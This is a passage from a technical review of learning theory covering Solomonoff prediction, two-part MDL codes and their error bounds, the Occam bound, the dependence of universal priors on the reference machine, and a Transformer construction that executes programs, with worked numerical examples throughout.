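Suppose μ gives the next bit a probability of 0.7 of being a 1, and a predictor says 0.6. The difference is 0.1 for each of the two possible bits, so the squared error at this step is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the predictor is the mixture of all hypotheses, the expected sum of these errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most

ln(1/w).

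For w = 2^(−20), this is about 14. The mixture's probability for a 1 is therefore off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 700 steps on average.

The proof uses dominance, which means that the mixture ξ satisfies ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x). The squared error at each step is at most the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities, which is the expected logarithm of their ratio. Over all the steps, the ratios multiply to μ(x)/ξ(x), so their logarithms add up to ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)). By dominance, this sum is never more than ln(1/w).

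Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, distinguished two ways to predict with the minimiser. Static prediction finds the minimiser for the data so far and uses its probabilities for the next symbol. Dynamic prediction finds a new minimiser for each possible continuation and compares the codelengths. If the data followed by a 0 take 105 bits and the data followed by a 1 take 103, the 1 gets four times the weight of the 0, or a probability of 0.8. Most practical methods are static. According to *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification*, dynamic prediction takes almost as much computation as the full mixture.

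Poland and Hutter bound the expected total error by 1/w + ln(1/w) for dynamic prediction with probabilities scaled to add up to one, and by 21/w for static prediction. With w = 2^(−20), these bounds are about 1 million and 22 million.

The term 1/w comes from the scaling. Let ϱ(x) be 2^(−L), where L is the minimum two-part codelength of x. Different hypotheses may be best for x0 and x1, so ϱ(x0) + ϱ(x1) can exceed ϱ(x), and the predictor must scale the probabilities down. The relative excess at x is the difference ϱ(x0) + ϱ(x1) − ϱ(x) divided by ϱ(x). The string x occurs with probability μ(x), which is at most ϱ(x)/w, so x adds at most 1/w times this difference to the expected error. Over all strings, these differences sum to at most one, because ϱ never exceeds the mixture.

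### A million wrong guesses

Poland and Hutter show with an example that the dynamic bound cannot be much smaller. In it, N hypotheses have equal weight, and each predicts one sequence with certainty. The true sequence is all 1s. The first false hypothesis predicts 0s from the start, the second predicts one 1 and then 0s, the third two 1s and then 0s, and so on. Each new 1 rules out exactly one false hypothesis.

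When N = 2^20, every surviving hypothesis describes the 1s seen so far in exactly 20 bits, so the minimum codelength never exceeds 20 bits. But at each of the first million or so steps, some surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 next and others with the same codelength predict a 1. The dynamic predictor gives both outcomes a probability of 1/2. The static predictor has to break the tie among the surviving hypotheses. If it always picks the one with the lowest number, it predicts a 0 with certainty and is wrong at each of these steps.

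| Predictor | Bound on total error for w = 2^(−20) | Total error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 14 | 1.3 |
| Dynamic | 1.05 million | 524,000 |
| Static, lowest number first | 22 million | 2.1 million |

The mixture predicts well because the one hypothesis that predicts a 0 has little weight compared with all the others combined. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, describes this as the difference between elimination and majority voting. When hypotheses predict with certainty, the minimiser may discard only one hypothesis after each mistake. A weighted majority discards at least half of the remaining weight after each mistake, so it makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, which is 20 here.

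A very small difference in codelength can therefore accompany a large difference in prediction. Hutter's earlier work gives another example, in which only the single shortest program is used to predict. That program is hardly longer than the codelength under Solomonoff's prior, but Hutter proves that when the data are generated partly by chance, its predictions need not converge to the true probabilities, whereas those of Solomonoff's prior do. Two-part codes avoid this failure because their hypotheses can be probabilistic.

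### The minimiser's predictions still converge

A finite bound on the total error, however large, means that large errors must eventually stop. With probability one, both the static and the dynamic predictions converge to the true probabilities. The bounds hold for any way of breaking ties. They also cover labels that depend on inputs, which may come in any order from any source.

Hutter's 2009 theorem extends this to predictions about the entire future, such as the probability that no 0 will ever appear again. For every countable list of hypotheses that contains μ, the largest difference between the minimiser's and μ's probabilities for any such event converges to zero with probability one. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and none is possible in general. If the truth is a billion 1s followed by 0s, and a simpler hypothesis predicts 1s forever, the learner needs a billion observations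 to tell them apart.

The minimiser need not converge to the true hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight 1/8 and predicts 0s with certainty, while a false one has weight 7/8 and gives the t-th bit a probability of 2^(−t) of being a 1. The false hypothesis gives an endless run of 0s a probability of about 0.29. Multiplied by its weight, this is about 0.25, which is more than the true hypothesis's 1/8. The false hypothesis therefore remains the minimiser forever, but its predictions soon become almost the same as the true ones.

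The harm done by a large total error depends on how the error is spread over the steps. Poland and Hutter give a second example in which every hypothesis is a coin, the true coin is fair, and the biases of the others get closer and closer to 1/2. The total error is again of order 1/w, but the error at step n shrinks roughly as 1/n for an extremely long time, which they consider tolerable. In the first example, the error stays large for about 1/w steps. In their later paper on coins, they give mild conditions on the prior under which the total error is about as small as for the mixture.

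### Ties between noise and memory

Ties also occur between a hypothesis that treats the data as noise and one that memorises them. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the labels are tosses of a fair coin. The hypothesis "fair coin" has a short program, but encoding the labels with it takes 1,000 bits. The hypothesis "exactly these labels" needs a program of about 1,000 bits, plus at most about 17 bits to specify where the table of labels ends, and encoding the labels with it then takes almost no bits. Under Shaw and colleagues' universal code U, the two totals therefore differ by at most about 17 bits plus a constant.

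That constant can decide which hypothesis has the shortest code. Suppose we halve all the weights in U and split the other half equally among the 2^1000 tables of exactly 1,000 labels, so that each table gets a weight of 2^(−1001). The new code is still universal, since halving the weights adds only one bit. It describes any 1,000 tosses in about 1,001 bits with the matching table, but needs 1,001 bits plus the length of the coin's program with the fair coin, so the table gives the shorter code.

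The two hypotheses make different predictions for toss 1,001. The fair coin correctly gives each label a probability of 1/2. The table has no entries past toss 1,000 but must still predict something. If it predicts 0 with near certainty, it is wrong half the time. If it gives 1 a probability of 2^(−30), each mistake adds 30 bits to its total code length, and after a few mistakes the fair coin has the shorter total. A learner can discover this only by collecting data beyond the first 1,000 tosses.

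Many hypotheses lie between these two. For example, "The first 500 labels are exactly these, and the rest are fair tosses" takes about 500 bits to state, and the remaining labels take about 500 more. All of these hypotheses have nearly the same total codelength.

### Separating regularity from noise

Algorithmic statistics is an attempt to choose among tied hypotheses by measuring how much of a description is regularity and how much is noise. Kolmogorov's two-part description of the data x uses a finite set S containing x and takes K(S) + log₂ |S| bits. This total can't be less than K(x) by more than a constant. A set whose total is within a constant of K(x) is optimal, and its shortest program is called an algorithmic sufficient statistic.

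If x is a string of 1,000 random bits, the set of all strings of that length is optimal, and so is the set containing only x, which corresponds to memorising. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi develop the theory of the minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest program that describes an optimal set. The K(S) bits of this program describe the regularity in x, and the log₂ |S| bits that pick x out of S are noise. For the random string, the minimal statistic contains little more than the number 1,000. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) notes that the set containing only x is sufficient but not minimal.

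The set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 250 ones has about 2^806 members, so picking one out takes about 806 bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that few members have a complexity much below 806, so this set gives the minimal statistic for most of them. The string 0001 repeated 250 times is an exception. A short program prints it, so the set isn't even optimal for this string.

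We can also limit K(S) to α bits. As α grows, the total falls at first, because more complex sets capture more of the regularity in x. Once the total reaches K(x), further bits can only specify details of the noise. Dividing S into 2^j equal parts and naming the part that contains x adds about j bits to the hypothesis and removes j bits from the noise, so the total stays level until S contains only x. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, for each α, the set with the shortest total is also one for which x is as typical as possible, up to logarithmic terms.

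No program can compute the minimal statistic. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) also proves that this statistic contains enough information to solve the halting problem for all programs up to a certain length, and that it can still include some noise. For certain rare strings, which Gács, Tromp and Vitányi call absolutely non-stochastic, the simplest adequate set is at least as complex as the string itself, so regularity and noise can't be separated. Even when they can be separated, the result describes only this string. To limit the number of mistakes on new data, we have to assume something about how the new data relate to the old.

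### A bound for independent examples

Suppose that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that new examples will come from the same distribution. We fix a prior P before seeing them. A hypothesis h that errs on a fraction r of new examples fits m independent ones without error with probability (1 − r)^m, which is at most e^(−rm). If

r ≥ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / m,

this probability is at most δ · P(h). Adding over all hypotheses gives at most δ, since the prior adds up to at most one. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all m examples has an error rate below its own limit. This result is known as the Occam bound.

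For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, ln(1/P(h)) is about 693, and at 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3. If the hypothesis fits 100,000 examples, its error rate on new ones is below 696/100,000, or just under 0.7 per cent. Each further 1,000 bits raises this limit by another 0.7 percentage points, so an additive constant that hardly affects the total codelength may matter a good deal to the limit. A hypothesis of a million bits would get a limit of 693 per cent, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

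The two-part total counts a bit of hypothesis and a bit of data alike, but the bound treats them differently, and its limit on the error rate rises with the length of the hypothesis. A table of 100,000 random binary labels takes about 100,000 bits, which gives a limit of 69 per cent, worse than guessing. A short rule that fits the same number of examples gets a useful limit.

When the hypothesis makes some mistakes on the sample, we need another version, which Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, state as

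error rate ≤ sample error rate + √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m).

For 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the square root is about 0.059. A hypothesis that errs on 10 per cent of the sample therefore errs on at most 15.9 per cent of new examples, with the same confidence.

We use independence in the proof when we multiply m factors of 1 − r. If the 100,000 examples were copies of a single photograph, a bad hypothesis would fit them all if it happened to label that photograph correctly. Shaw and colleagues' theorem still holds for the copies because it only compares descriptions of the same labels, but it doesn't limit errors on other photographs.

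### When no hypothesis is true

The convergence results fail if the true distribution is not on the list of hypotheses. Hutter says it is an exaggeration to claim that minimum description length can be used even then. The method can still be applied, but he says it works well only if the truth is at least close to some hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford construct a case in which the hypothesis that minimises the code length stays bad no matter how much data arrives.

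The learner chooses among classifiers that output 0 or 1, and encodes a classifier's mistakes as if they were equally likely on every input. One good classifier errs on 20 per cent of examples, and infinitely many bad ones each err on 35 per cent. The bad classifiers err only on hard examples, which make up 70 per cent of the total. On a hard example, each bad classifier is wrong independently with probability 1/2.

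In a sample of 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. A given bad classifier gets all the hard ones right with probability 2^(−7000), so we can expect one of roughly the first 2^7000 bad classifiers to fit the whole sample. The prior gives the k-th classifier a weight of not much less than 1/k, so naming this one takes about 7,000 bits. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but encoding which 2,000 or so examples it gets wrong takes about 7,200, so the bad classifier has the shorter code. With 100,000 examples the gap is about ten times as large, although a different bad classifier then has the shortest code.

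Grünwald and Langford prove that for large samples the minimiser almost certainly has a higher error rate than the good classifier. The gap can be arbitrarily close to 0.161 when the good classifier errs on 20 per cent of cases. The Bayesian mixture, which averages over the classifiers, fails in the same way. The possible gap is much smaller if the prior weights fall as 1/k² or faster.

Minimising the square-root bound does select the good classifier. With δ = 1/m and 100,000 examples, the bound limits the good classifier's error rate on new examples to about 21 per cent. The limit for the bad classifier is about 49 per cent, even though it fits the training examples perfectly, because its name takes 70,000 bits. The codelength and the bound weigh bits against mistakes at different rates, and only the bound is designed to limit mistakes on new examples.

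A richer list of hypotheses would also solve the problem. For example, it could include a rule that checks the first 50 bad classifiers. If they all agree, the example is almost certainly easy, so the rule assigns their answer a probability close to 1. Otherwise it assigns probability 0.8 to the good classifier's answer. This rule errs on only 14 per cent of examples and encodes 10,000 labels in about 5,050 bits. A universal two-part code includes this rule among its hypotheses, and selects it over both the good and the bad classifiers if the rule's program is shorter than about 1,900 bits.

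Poland and Hutter point out that the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures contains the true distribution as long as some computable random process generates the data. They consider this a very weak assumption. Assuming that the class contains the truth is much stronger for a learner limited to one kind of classifier or to networks of a fixed size.

### Compression and generalisation in image classifiers

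*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a measure of compression tracks how well neural networks handle new images. It uses a prequential code, in which Alice sends Bob the labels without describing the network. They agree on a training procedure and divide the labels into blocks. Alice encodes the first block with equal probabilities for all classes. Both then train the same network on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second. They train on both blocks before she encodes the third, and so on. Once Bob has all the labels, he can train the final network himself.

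The regret is the length of this code minus the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same labels. Yang and colleagues interpret it as the number of bits needed to describe the model. They compare it with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones.

They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks came in three depths, with three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each combination ran with four random seeds on each of five subsets of 15,000 images, using up to 40 blocks. Only networks with a training accuracy above 85 per cent counted. The table gives the linear (Pearson) correlation of three measures with the generalisation gap:

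| Measure | Gap in loss | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Estimated information about the training data in the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Estimated information in weights and internal representations combined | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The regret's advantage was smaller when only the order of the networks was compared. Its Spearman rank correlation with the gap in loss was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the best of the other measures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlations across 99 networks were again above 0.9. Three of these networks had learned so little that their regret was negative.

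These correlations are strong, but they follow partly from how the codelength is defined. Alice encodes each block with a network that has not yet trained on it, so the prequential codelength is a sum of losses on unseen images. A network that generalises poorly will tend to have a long code for that reason alone. A two-part code does not test the hypothesis on unseen images, because the hypothesis may depend on all the labels.

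Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test errors from the expected regret, but for deterministic training the bound allows every test label to be wrong. They start from an existing theorem, which rules out a number of test errors only if a random split into m training and n test examples would put that many of the errors in the test set with a probability below some threshold. They then include the split itself in the description of the network, which divides the threshold by the number of possible splits and so pushes it below the probability of any single split. Even the most extreme case, in which there are n errors and all of them fall in the test set, has the probability of one split, so the theorem never rules out any number of test errors, however small the regret is.

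The evidence for a link between compression and generalisation comes from the experiments, which concern the prequential code. Yang and colleagues did not train any of their 639 networks to minimise a two-part codelength, although Shaw and colleagues do this in an experiment on parity.

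## Does the choice of reference machine bring the prior back?

A universal prior depends on a reference machine that someone has to choose before the data arrive, just as Alice and Bob had to choose weights for their nine coins. By the invariance theorem, a different choice changes codelengths by at most a constant. The objection is that this constant can be larger than the whole dataset and can determine what the learner predicts.

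### How large the constant can be

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses. He then defines a second machine that prints s when given the program 0 and, when given a program that begins with 1, runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, and its shortest program for any string is at most one bit longer than the ordinary machine's. But it prints s from a single bit, while the ordinary machine almost certainly needs about a million. The second machine looks contrived, but the definition of universality does not exclude it.

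The interpreter can be much shorter when nobody has rigged the machines. A Turing machine with k states and two symbols has a table of 2k rules. Each rule gives one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move, and either one of k states to enter or an instruction to halt. The table takes 2k · log₂(4(k + 1)) bits, which is about 46 bits for 5 states and 1,730 bits for 100. If the reference machine accepts other machines in this form, the table can serve as the interpreter, with a few more bits to mark its end.

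Even 1,730 bits is more than the 1,000 bits needed to record a thousand coin tosses without compression. In the Occam bound with 100,000 examples, those extra bits would raise the limit on the error rate by 1.2 percentage points. An interpreter for a practical programming language can easily take up a megabyte, or 8 million bits.

The choice of machine also affects predictions. After ten 0s, most people expect another 0. A Python program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s, so a prior based on Python seems to support that expectation. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) points out that this depends on which operations are basic in the language. Neth calls a machine "natural" if endless 0s have the shorter program and "gruesome" if the switch to 1s does. "Gruesome" comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an emerald grue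 if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for the next one.

A gruesome machine is easy to build. Let U be a natural monotone machine, and let G be a machine that first reads ten bits of its program. If they are all 0, G runs the rest of the program on U. Otherwise, G runs the rest on U until U has output ten bits, then prints 1s forever. G is universal, and its codelengths exceed those of U by at most ten bits. But only one program in 1,024 begins with ten 0s, so after any ten bits of data, G assigns a probability of at least 1,023/1,024 to the next bit being 1. We could replace the endless 1s with any other continuation. Leike and Hutter proved a general result of this kind: a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily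 over the sequences of any one length (cited in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026).

### Waiting for more data

The usual reply is that the constant matters less as data accumulate. If the eleventh bit is a 0, it rules out all the programs that made G predict a 1, and from then on G predicts exactly as U does.

We can also bound the number of bad predictions in general. Suppose a machine's codelengths exceed those of U by at most c bits, and U encodes the whole sequence in 300 bits. Each time the other machine gives the true next bit a probability of 1/1,024 or less, its codelength grows by at least 10 bits, so it can make at most (300 + c)/10 such predictions. This is 31 if c is 10, but about 100,000 if c is a million.

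Neth derives convergence from a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. The theorem applies to two priors if every event with positive probability under the first also has positive probability under the second. The largest difference between their probabilities for any future event then shrinks to zero, with probability one according to the first prior. Universal priors dominate one another, so once we normalise them into measures, any two of them meet the theorem's condition in both directions. Convergence with probability one still allows exceptions, and Sterkenburg notes that there are sequences on which two universal priors never come to agree.

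Sterkenburg's main objection to this reply is that it depends on the order in which we choose the machines and the sequence. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the sequence grows, but for any fixed sequence, we can find two machines for which the difference is as large as we like. Anyone with a finite dataset has already fixed the sequence, so convergence gives them no reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

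### Putting background knowledge first

A real learner has seen much more than ten bits. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) treat all of a reasoner's evidence as one history and ask how it will continue. Suppose we put everything we already know, h, before the new data x. A constant that is large compared with the length of x may be small compared with the length of h, and we can hope that the errors caused by a bad choice of machine will fall on h rather than x.

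This works against G, but not against a machine rigged to go wrong later. If we replace "ten bits have come out" with "a million bits have come out" in the definition of G, the new machine gives every string of up to a million bits the same probability as U does. After any million bits, it gives a 1 a probability of at least 1,023/1,024. Its definition is hardly longer than G's, because a million is easy to describe. The invariance theorem limits the total excess on h and x together, but that excess can fall entirely on x.

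Another difficulty is that joining separate texts into one history can add information that is in none of them, for example if someone has sorted them (Young 2026, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*).

### Finding a natural machine

Müller tried to define "natural" exactly. His rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. This suggests that a machine is unnatural if other machines need long programs to imitate it.

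To turn this into weights, he considered a random walk among universal machines. After reading one bit, a machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would, usually a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. A coin toss chooses the bit, unless only one bit leads to a universal machine, in which case the walk takes that bit. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine settled to a fixed value, and these values added up to one, they could serve as natural weights.

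Müller proved that no such values exist. He constructed an infinite sequence of universal machines in which the probability of moving from one machine to the next approaches one very quickly. A walk that enters the sequence therefore has a positive probability of never leaving it.

A second proof uses symmetry. Suppose we change every machine to print s wherever it would have printed 0, and vice versa. This doesn't affect which machines can imitate which, or with what programs, so weights based only on imitation must be the same for a machine and its renamed version. But there are infinitely many ways to rename the outputs, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to one.

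Müller found smaller sets of machines that do have natural weights. But renaming the machines' outputs produces another set that is just as good, and he argues that every attempt to remove machine dependence will leave at least this ambiguity. One could still prefer a machine for other reasons, such as being easy to build. Sterkenburg replies that the theory recommends all universal priors equally, so arguing for one machine looks like arguing for a particular prior.

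### Averaging over machines

Young instead gives every universal machine Uᵢ a positive weight H(Uᵢ) and averages their priors Pᵢ:

P(x) = H(U₁)P₁(x) + H(U₂)P₂(x) + H(U₃)P₃(x) + …

The weights form a hyperprior, a prior over priors. The average is the prior of some universal machine. Young also proves the converse, that every universal machine's prior is such an average. Averaging therefore produces the same set of priors as the universal machines do, and we have to choose a hyperprior instead of a machine. If the hyperprior gives enough weight to G, the average still expects a 1 after ten 0s.

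The hyperprior does help with separate texts, because we can update it after each one, in any order, by multiplying every machine's weight by the probability it gave that text. Suppose one of the weighted machines generates the texts, and its starting weight is 2^(−300). The total codelength for any number of texts then exceeds the codelength under the true distribution by at most 300 bits, which is at most 0.3 bits per text for 1,000 texts.

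Young also applies this bound to non-universal generators by using a universal machine that imitates them, but the bound fails in that case. Suppose every text is a run of ten 0s. Every universal machine gives this text a probability below one, so the probability it gives to n copies shrinks to zero as n grows, and so does the weighted average. The true generator gives the n copies probability one, so no constant bounds the excess. The bound holds if the hyperprior includes all machines, universal or not.

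### Neth's dilemma

These replies defend priors that no program can compute. Supporters usually respond to incomputability by pointing to approximations, such as a program that searches for short descriptions for a limited time and uses the best ones it has found. Neth argues that this response conflicts with the appeal to the long run.

A usable approximation must be computable. Neth also requires it to be a probability measure, because someone whose probabilities break the rules of probability may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. By the diagonal argument, every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence positive probability, and then the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees agreement between the two.

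The disagreement may even grow. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that applies when prior A gives positive probability to an event that prior B excludes. A must then also give positive probability to the two priors moving towards the greatest possible disagreement as both are updated on the same data. Suppose A divides its weight equally between a fair coin and a sequence of endless 0s, while B puts all its weight on the fair coin. After ten 0s, A gives endless 0s a probability of 1,024/1,025, while B still gives them zero. With more 0s, A's probability moves closer to one and B's stays at zero.

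Supporters who rely on convergence therefore need a prior that nobody can compute. If they use computable approximations instead, the effects of their choice of machine and approximation method may last forever.

Neth considers two possible solutions. The first is to accept only approximations that rule out the same events. These would agree in the long run, but they would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid such assumptions. The second is for a reasoner to hold the universal prior as her real opinion and use approximations only to calculate. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior when everything it does follows from a computable one.

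The argument shows that well-designed approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, though they may still agree in practice. Two people can settle a dispute by adopting the average of their priors, which adds at most one bit to each person's code length. But the average is computable too, so it excludes some computable sequence that a third person's prior may allow.

### One more inductive assumption

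Sterkenburg argues that the theory can't exclude even a fair coin as an approximation to a universal prior. For any computable method of prediction, we can design a universal machine that imitates only this method within a given limit on computation. The method then approximates that machine's prior. Telling researchers to approximate "the" universal prior therefore rules out no computable method, and Sterkenburg thinks it amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

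A preference for simplicity doesn't narrow the choice either. Sterkenburg's result on biased coins implies that the preference for short programs is a feature of one way of writing these priors down. Every prior also favours simplicity in some language, since we can always construct a code that gives its most probable strings the shortest codewords. Sterkenburg attributes the success of universal priors to dominance, which doesn't depend on how we describe them.

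He applies this to work by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on neural networks with randomly chosen weights. They found that these networks are less likely to compute functions that are harder to compress with a standard algorithm. Sterkenburg finds this interesting, but sees no gain in calling the standard algorithm a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks researchers should ask which data this particular preference suits. Every method a computer can run has such a preference, which helps with some data and hurts with others.

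The guarantee for universal two-part codes holds despite this criticism, because its proof compares codelengths and doesn't assume that short programs are more likely to be true. But the criticism is a reason not to use the guarantee as evidence that the minimiser is simple in a sense independent of the machine.

### Measuring complexity from what the observer already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that a learner needs some initial preference. They illustrate this with an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are integers from 0 to 18. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit these observations, and equal numbers of them give each possible value at 0. For example, f(x) = x gives 0 there, while f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, gives 9. Past experience with other functions doesn't help by itself, because predicting the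 next function from earlier ones is a problem of the same kind.

They propose preferring hypotheses that are accessible to the observer instead of looking for an absolute measure of simplicity. Let q be an infinite string that contains everything the observer can look up, such as a snapshot of the web. Programs on the reference machine may consult q, and M^q is Solomonoff's prior M for that machine. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a short command can fetch it from q.

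Using another programming language adds few bits to a program in the same way. If q contains a megabyte interpreter, the program needs only the interpreter's address, and 40 bits are enough to distinguish a trillion addresses. We can make the same change in a universal two-part code by replacing K(f) with the length of the shortest program that computes f with access to q. But adding information to q does not always help. If q contained every possible book, the address of a book would be about as long as the book.

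Now let μ_p be a rival predictor with program p, which may contain any amount of data. Ebtekar and colleagues define the information in p about x as

I(p : x) = log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)],

where M^(p,q) is the prior of an observer who can consult both p and q. This is the number of bits that access to p would save in encoding x. Their theorem states that, for every x,

−log₂ M^q(x) ≤ −log₂ μ_p(x) + I(p : x) + c,

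where c depends only on the reference machine. The proof is short. An observer with access to p can run it, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μ_p(x). Taking logarithms and substituting the definition of I gives the result.

The older bound included the full length of the rival's program, which made it useless against a compressor of 8 million bits. The new bound includes only the information the program contains about x. A million random bits in the rival's program add almost nothing to the bound if they are unrelated to x, but they add about a million bits if they are the labels to be predicted.

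By itself, the theorem adds little to the definition of I. A second theorem makes it useful by limiting how much information a designer can put into p. Suppose an l-bit program outputs p, using q and coin tosses. The expected value of I(p : x) is then at most l plus a constant, and the chance of exceeding this limit by 10 bits or more is at most one in 1,024. A designer who uses a short method and only what is in q will therefore rarely produce a predictor that does much better than M^q.

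To apply this to a human designer, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that physical processes, including those in her brain, are computable. The string q must also contain everything she knows. She is then unlikely to find anything that predicts much better than M^q, although M^q isn't guaranteed to predict well.

The theorem also covers only losses measured in bits. Suppose instead that a predictor must output 0 or 1 and we count its mistakes. The diagonal argument gives a sequence on which a predictor based on M^q is wrong every time, while one of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Both rules are simple enough that I is close to zero, so no similar bound holds for the number of mistakes.

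Where we put background knowledge also affects the predictions and the bounds. If a long run of 0s comes before the new data in the same sequence, the probability that the next bit is 1 approaches zero as the run grows. If the run is in q instead and the new data start a fresh sequence, that probability stays above a fixed positive value. The second arrangement gives a separate bound for each new dataset, but each bound includes the constant. With a constant of 200 bits, the bounds for 100 datasets together allow 20,000 extra bits.

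The theorem still requires a reference machine. One universal machine prints 1s forever unless its program begins with a million 0s, in which case it runs the rest on U. With this machine, c would be about a million bits, and nothing in q could reduce it, because no program could read q before those million 0s. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that people agree on a minimal machine, perhaps one suggested by physics, on which the few interpreters used in their proofs are short. This excludes the machine above, but not a version of G that can read q, on which each interpreter would be only ten bits longer. The theorem therefore allows an observer to expect a 1 after ten 0s, and limits only the loss from that expectation.

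The bound holds for every finite x, so it doesn't depend on long-run convergence, which is one side of Neth's dilemma. The other side remains because M^q is incomputable, and the bound doesn't automatically hold for a program that approximates M^q.

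## What remains of the guarantee when time and memory are limited?

No program can compute C(Y | X), the minimum that every universal two-part code reaches up to a constant. The argument is the same as for K. If a program could compute C, a short program could use it to find labels for the inputs 1 to n whose minimum is about n bits. Adding a look-up routine to that short program would give a short description of the same labels, which contradicts the minimum.

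A search can still find shorter and shorter descriptions. But *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows that for any limit on the number of steps each program may run and any margin of error, the resulting estimate of the shortest description's length is too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

Stopping the search early is also risky with two-part codes, because a shorter total code length can come with a worse hypothesis. Adriaans and Vitányi show in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* that the data can be less typical of the new hypothesis than of the old one. Each step is sure to improve the fit only if every hypothesis along the way has its shortest possible description, which no algorithm can ensure. The hypothesis with the shortest total has almost the best fit, but the learner may not know when the search has reached it.

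### Complexity within limits

Shaw and colleagues make the problem finite by restricting the programs. Let R stand for two limits, one on the number of steps and one on the number of memory cells used on each tape. The bounded complexity K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f on the reference machine and stays within both limits on every input. If there is no such program, K_R(f) is infinite. The corresponding minimum for a dataset is

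C_R(Y | X) = min over f of [K_R(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f)].

A program can compute C_R to any accuracy by trying every case. The number of cases is finite because a machine that takes at most 1,000 steps reads at most 1,000 bits of its program and 1,000 symbols of its input. But there are far too many to try in practice, since even 100 bits can form about 10^30 different strings.

Raising the time and memory limits can only admit more programs, so it never increases K_R(f). But the invariance theorem does not hold for fixed limits, because an interpreter takes extra steps. A program that finishes in time on one machine may run out of time when another machine simulates it.

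A real network also has a fixed size, so it can't represent every computable function, and no code based on it alone can be universal. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of codes M_R, one for each pair of limits. The family is asymptotically optimal if

L*_{M_R}(Y | X) ≤ C_R(Y | X) + c for all R, X and Y.

The constant c must be the same for every resource limit R. Only finitely many programs can run within a given R, so if c could grow with R, any code that gave a finite codelength to each function they compute would satisfy the guarantee. That would include a code that uses the same number of bits for every weight of a network, even though its codelengths grow with the size of the network when the function stays the same.

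### A Transformer that runs programs

A Transformer is a neural network that represents each symbol of its input as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions, and a small network then updates the list at each position separately.

Shaw and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal family exists for Transformer encoders, in which every position can draw on every other. Their proof makes the Transformer imitate the reference machine. ALTA, a compiler that translates symbolic programs into Transformer weights, converts any program z into weights that compute the same function.

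The Transformer receives a row of extra symbols, called prompt tokens, before the actual input, and their embeddings store the program z. Each embedding is a list of numbers that belongs to the network's weights. In the first prompt token's embedding, one number is 1 if the first bit of z is 1, and −1 if that bit is 0. The second token's embedding stores the second bit in the same way, and so on. Tokens beyond the end of the program can hold any value, because the machine halts before reading them. The prompt token positions also serve as the cells of the machine's work and output tapes.

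The remaining weights act as an interpreter, and they are the same for every program. Each layer carries out one step of the machine:

1. Attention fetches the symbols at the current positions of the machine's reading heads.
2. The small network looks up the machine's rule for these symbols and its current state.
3. The network writes any new symbols and marks the new positions of the heads.

All layers share one set of weights, so a limit of 1,000 steps requires 1,002 layers but no more weights than a limit of 10 steps. The last two layers turn the output tapes into scores for the labels. To produce a score of 3/4, for example, the network stores 3 at one position, marks that position and three others that hold 0, and uses attention to average the four. The imitation is exact only in an idealised limit in which attention selects positions perfectly.

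The last ingredient is the prior, which assigns probability 2^(−|z|) to the weights compiled from a program z of |z| bits and zero to every other setting of the weights. A 300-bit program therefore adds 300 bits to the codelength whether the Transformer has room for 1,000 prompt tokens or a million. The shortest description of a function f takes exactly K_R(f) bits, so the minimum codelength is C_R(Y | X) and the family meets the definition with c = 0.

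### Checking the limit theorem

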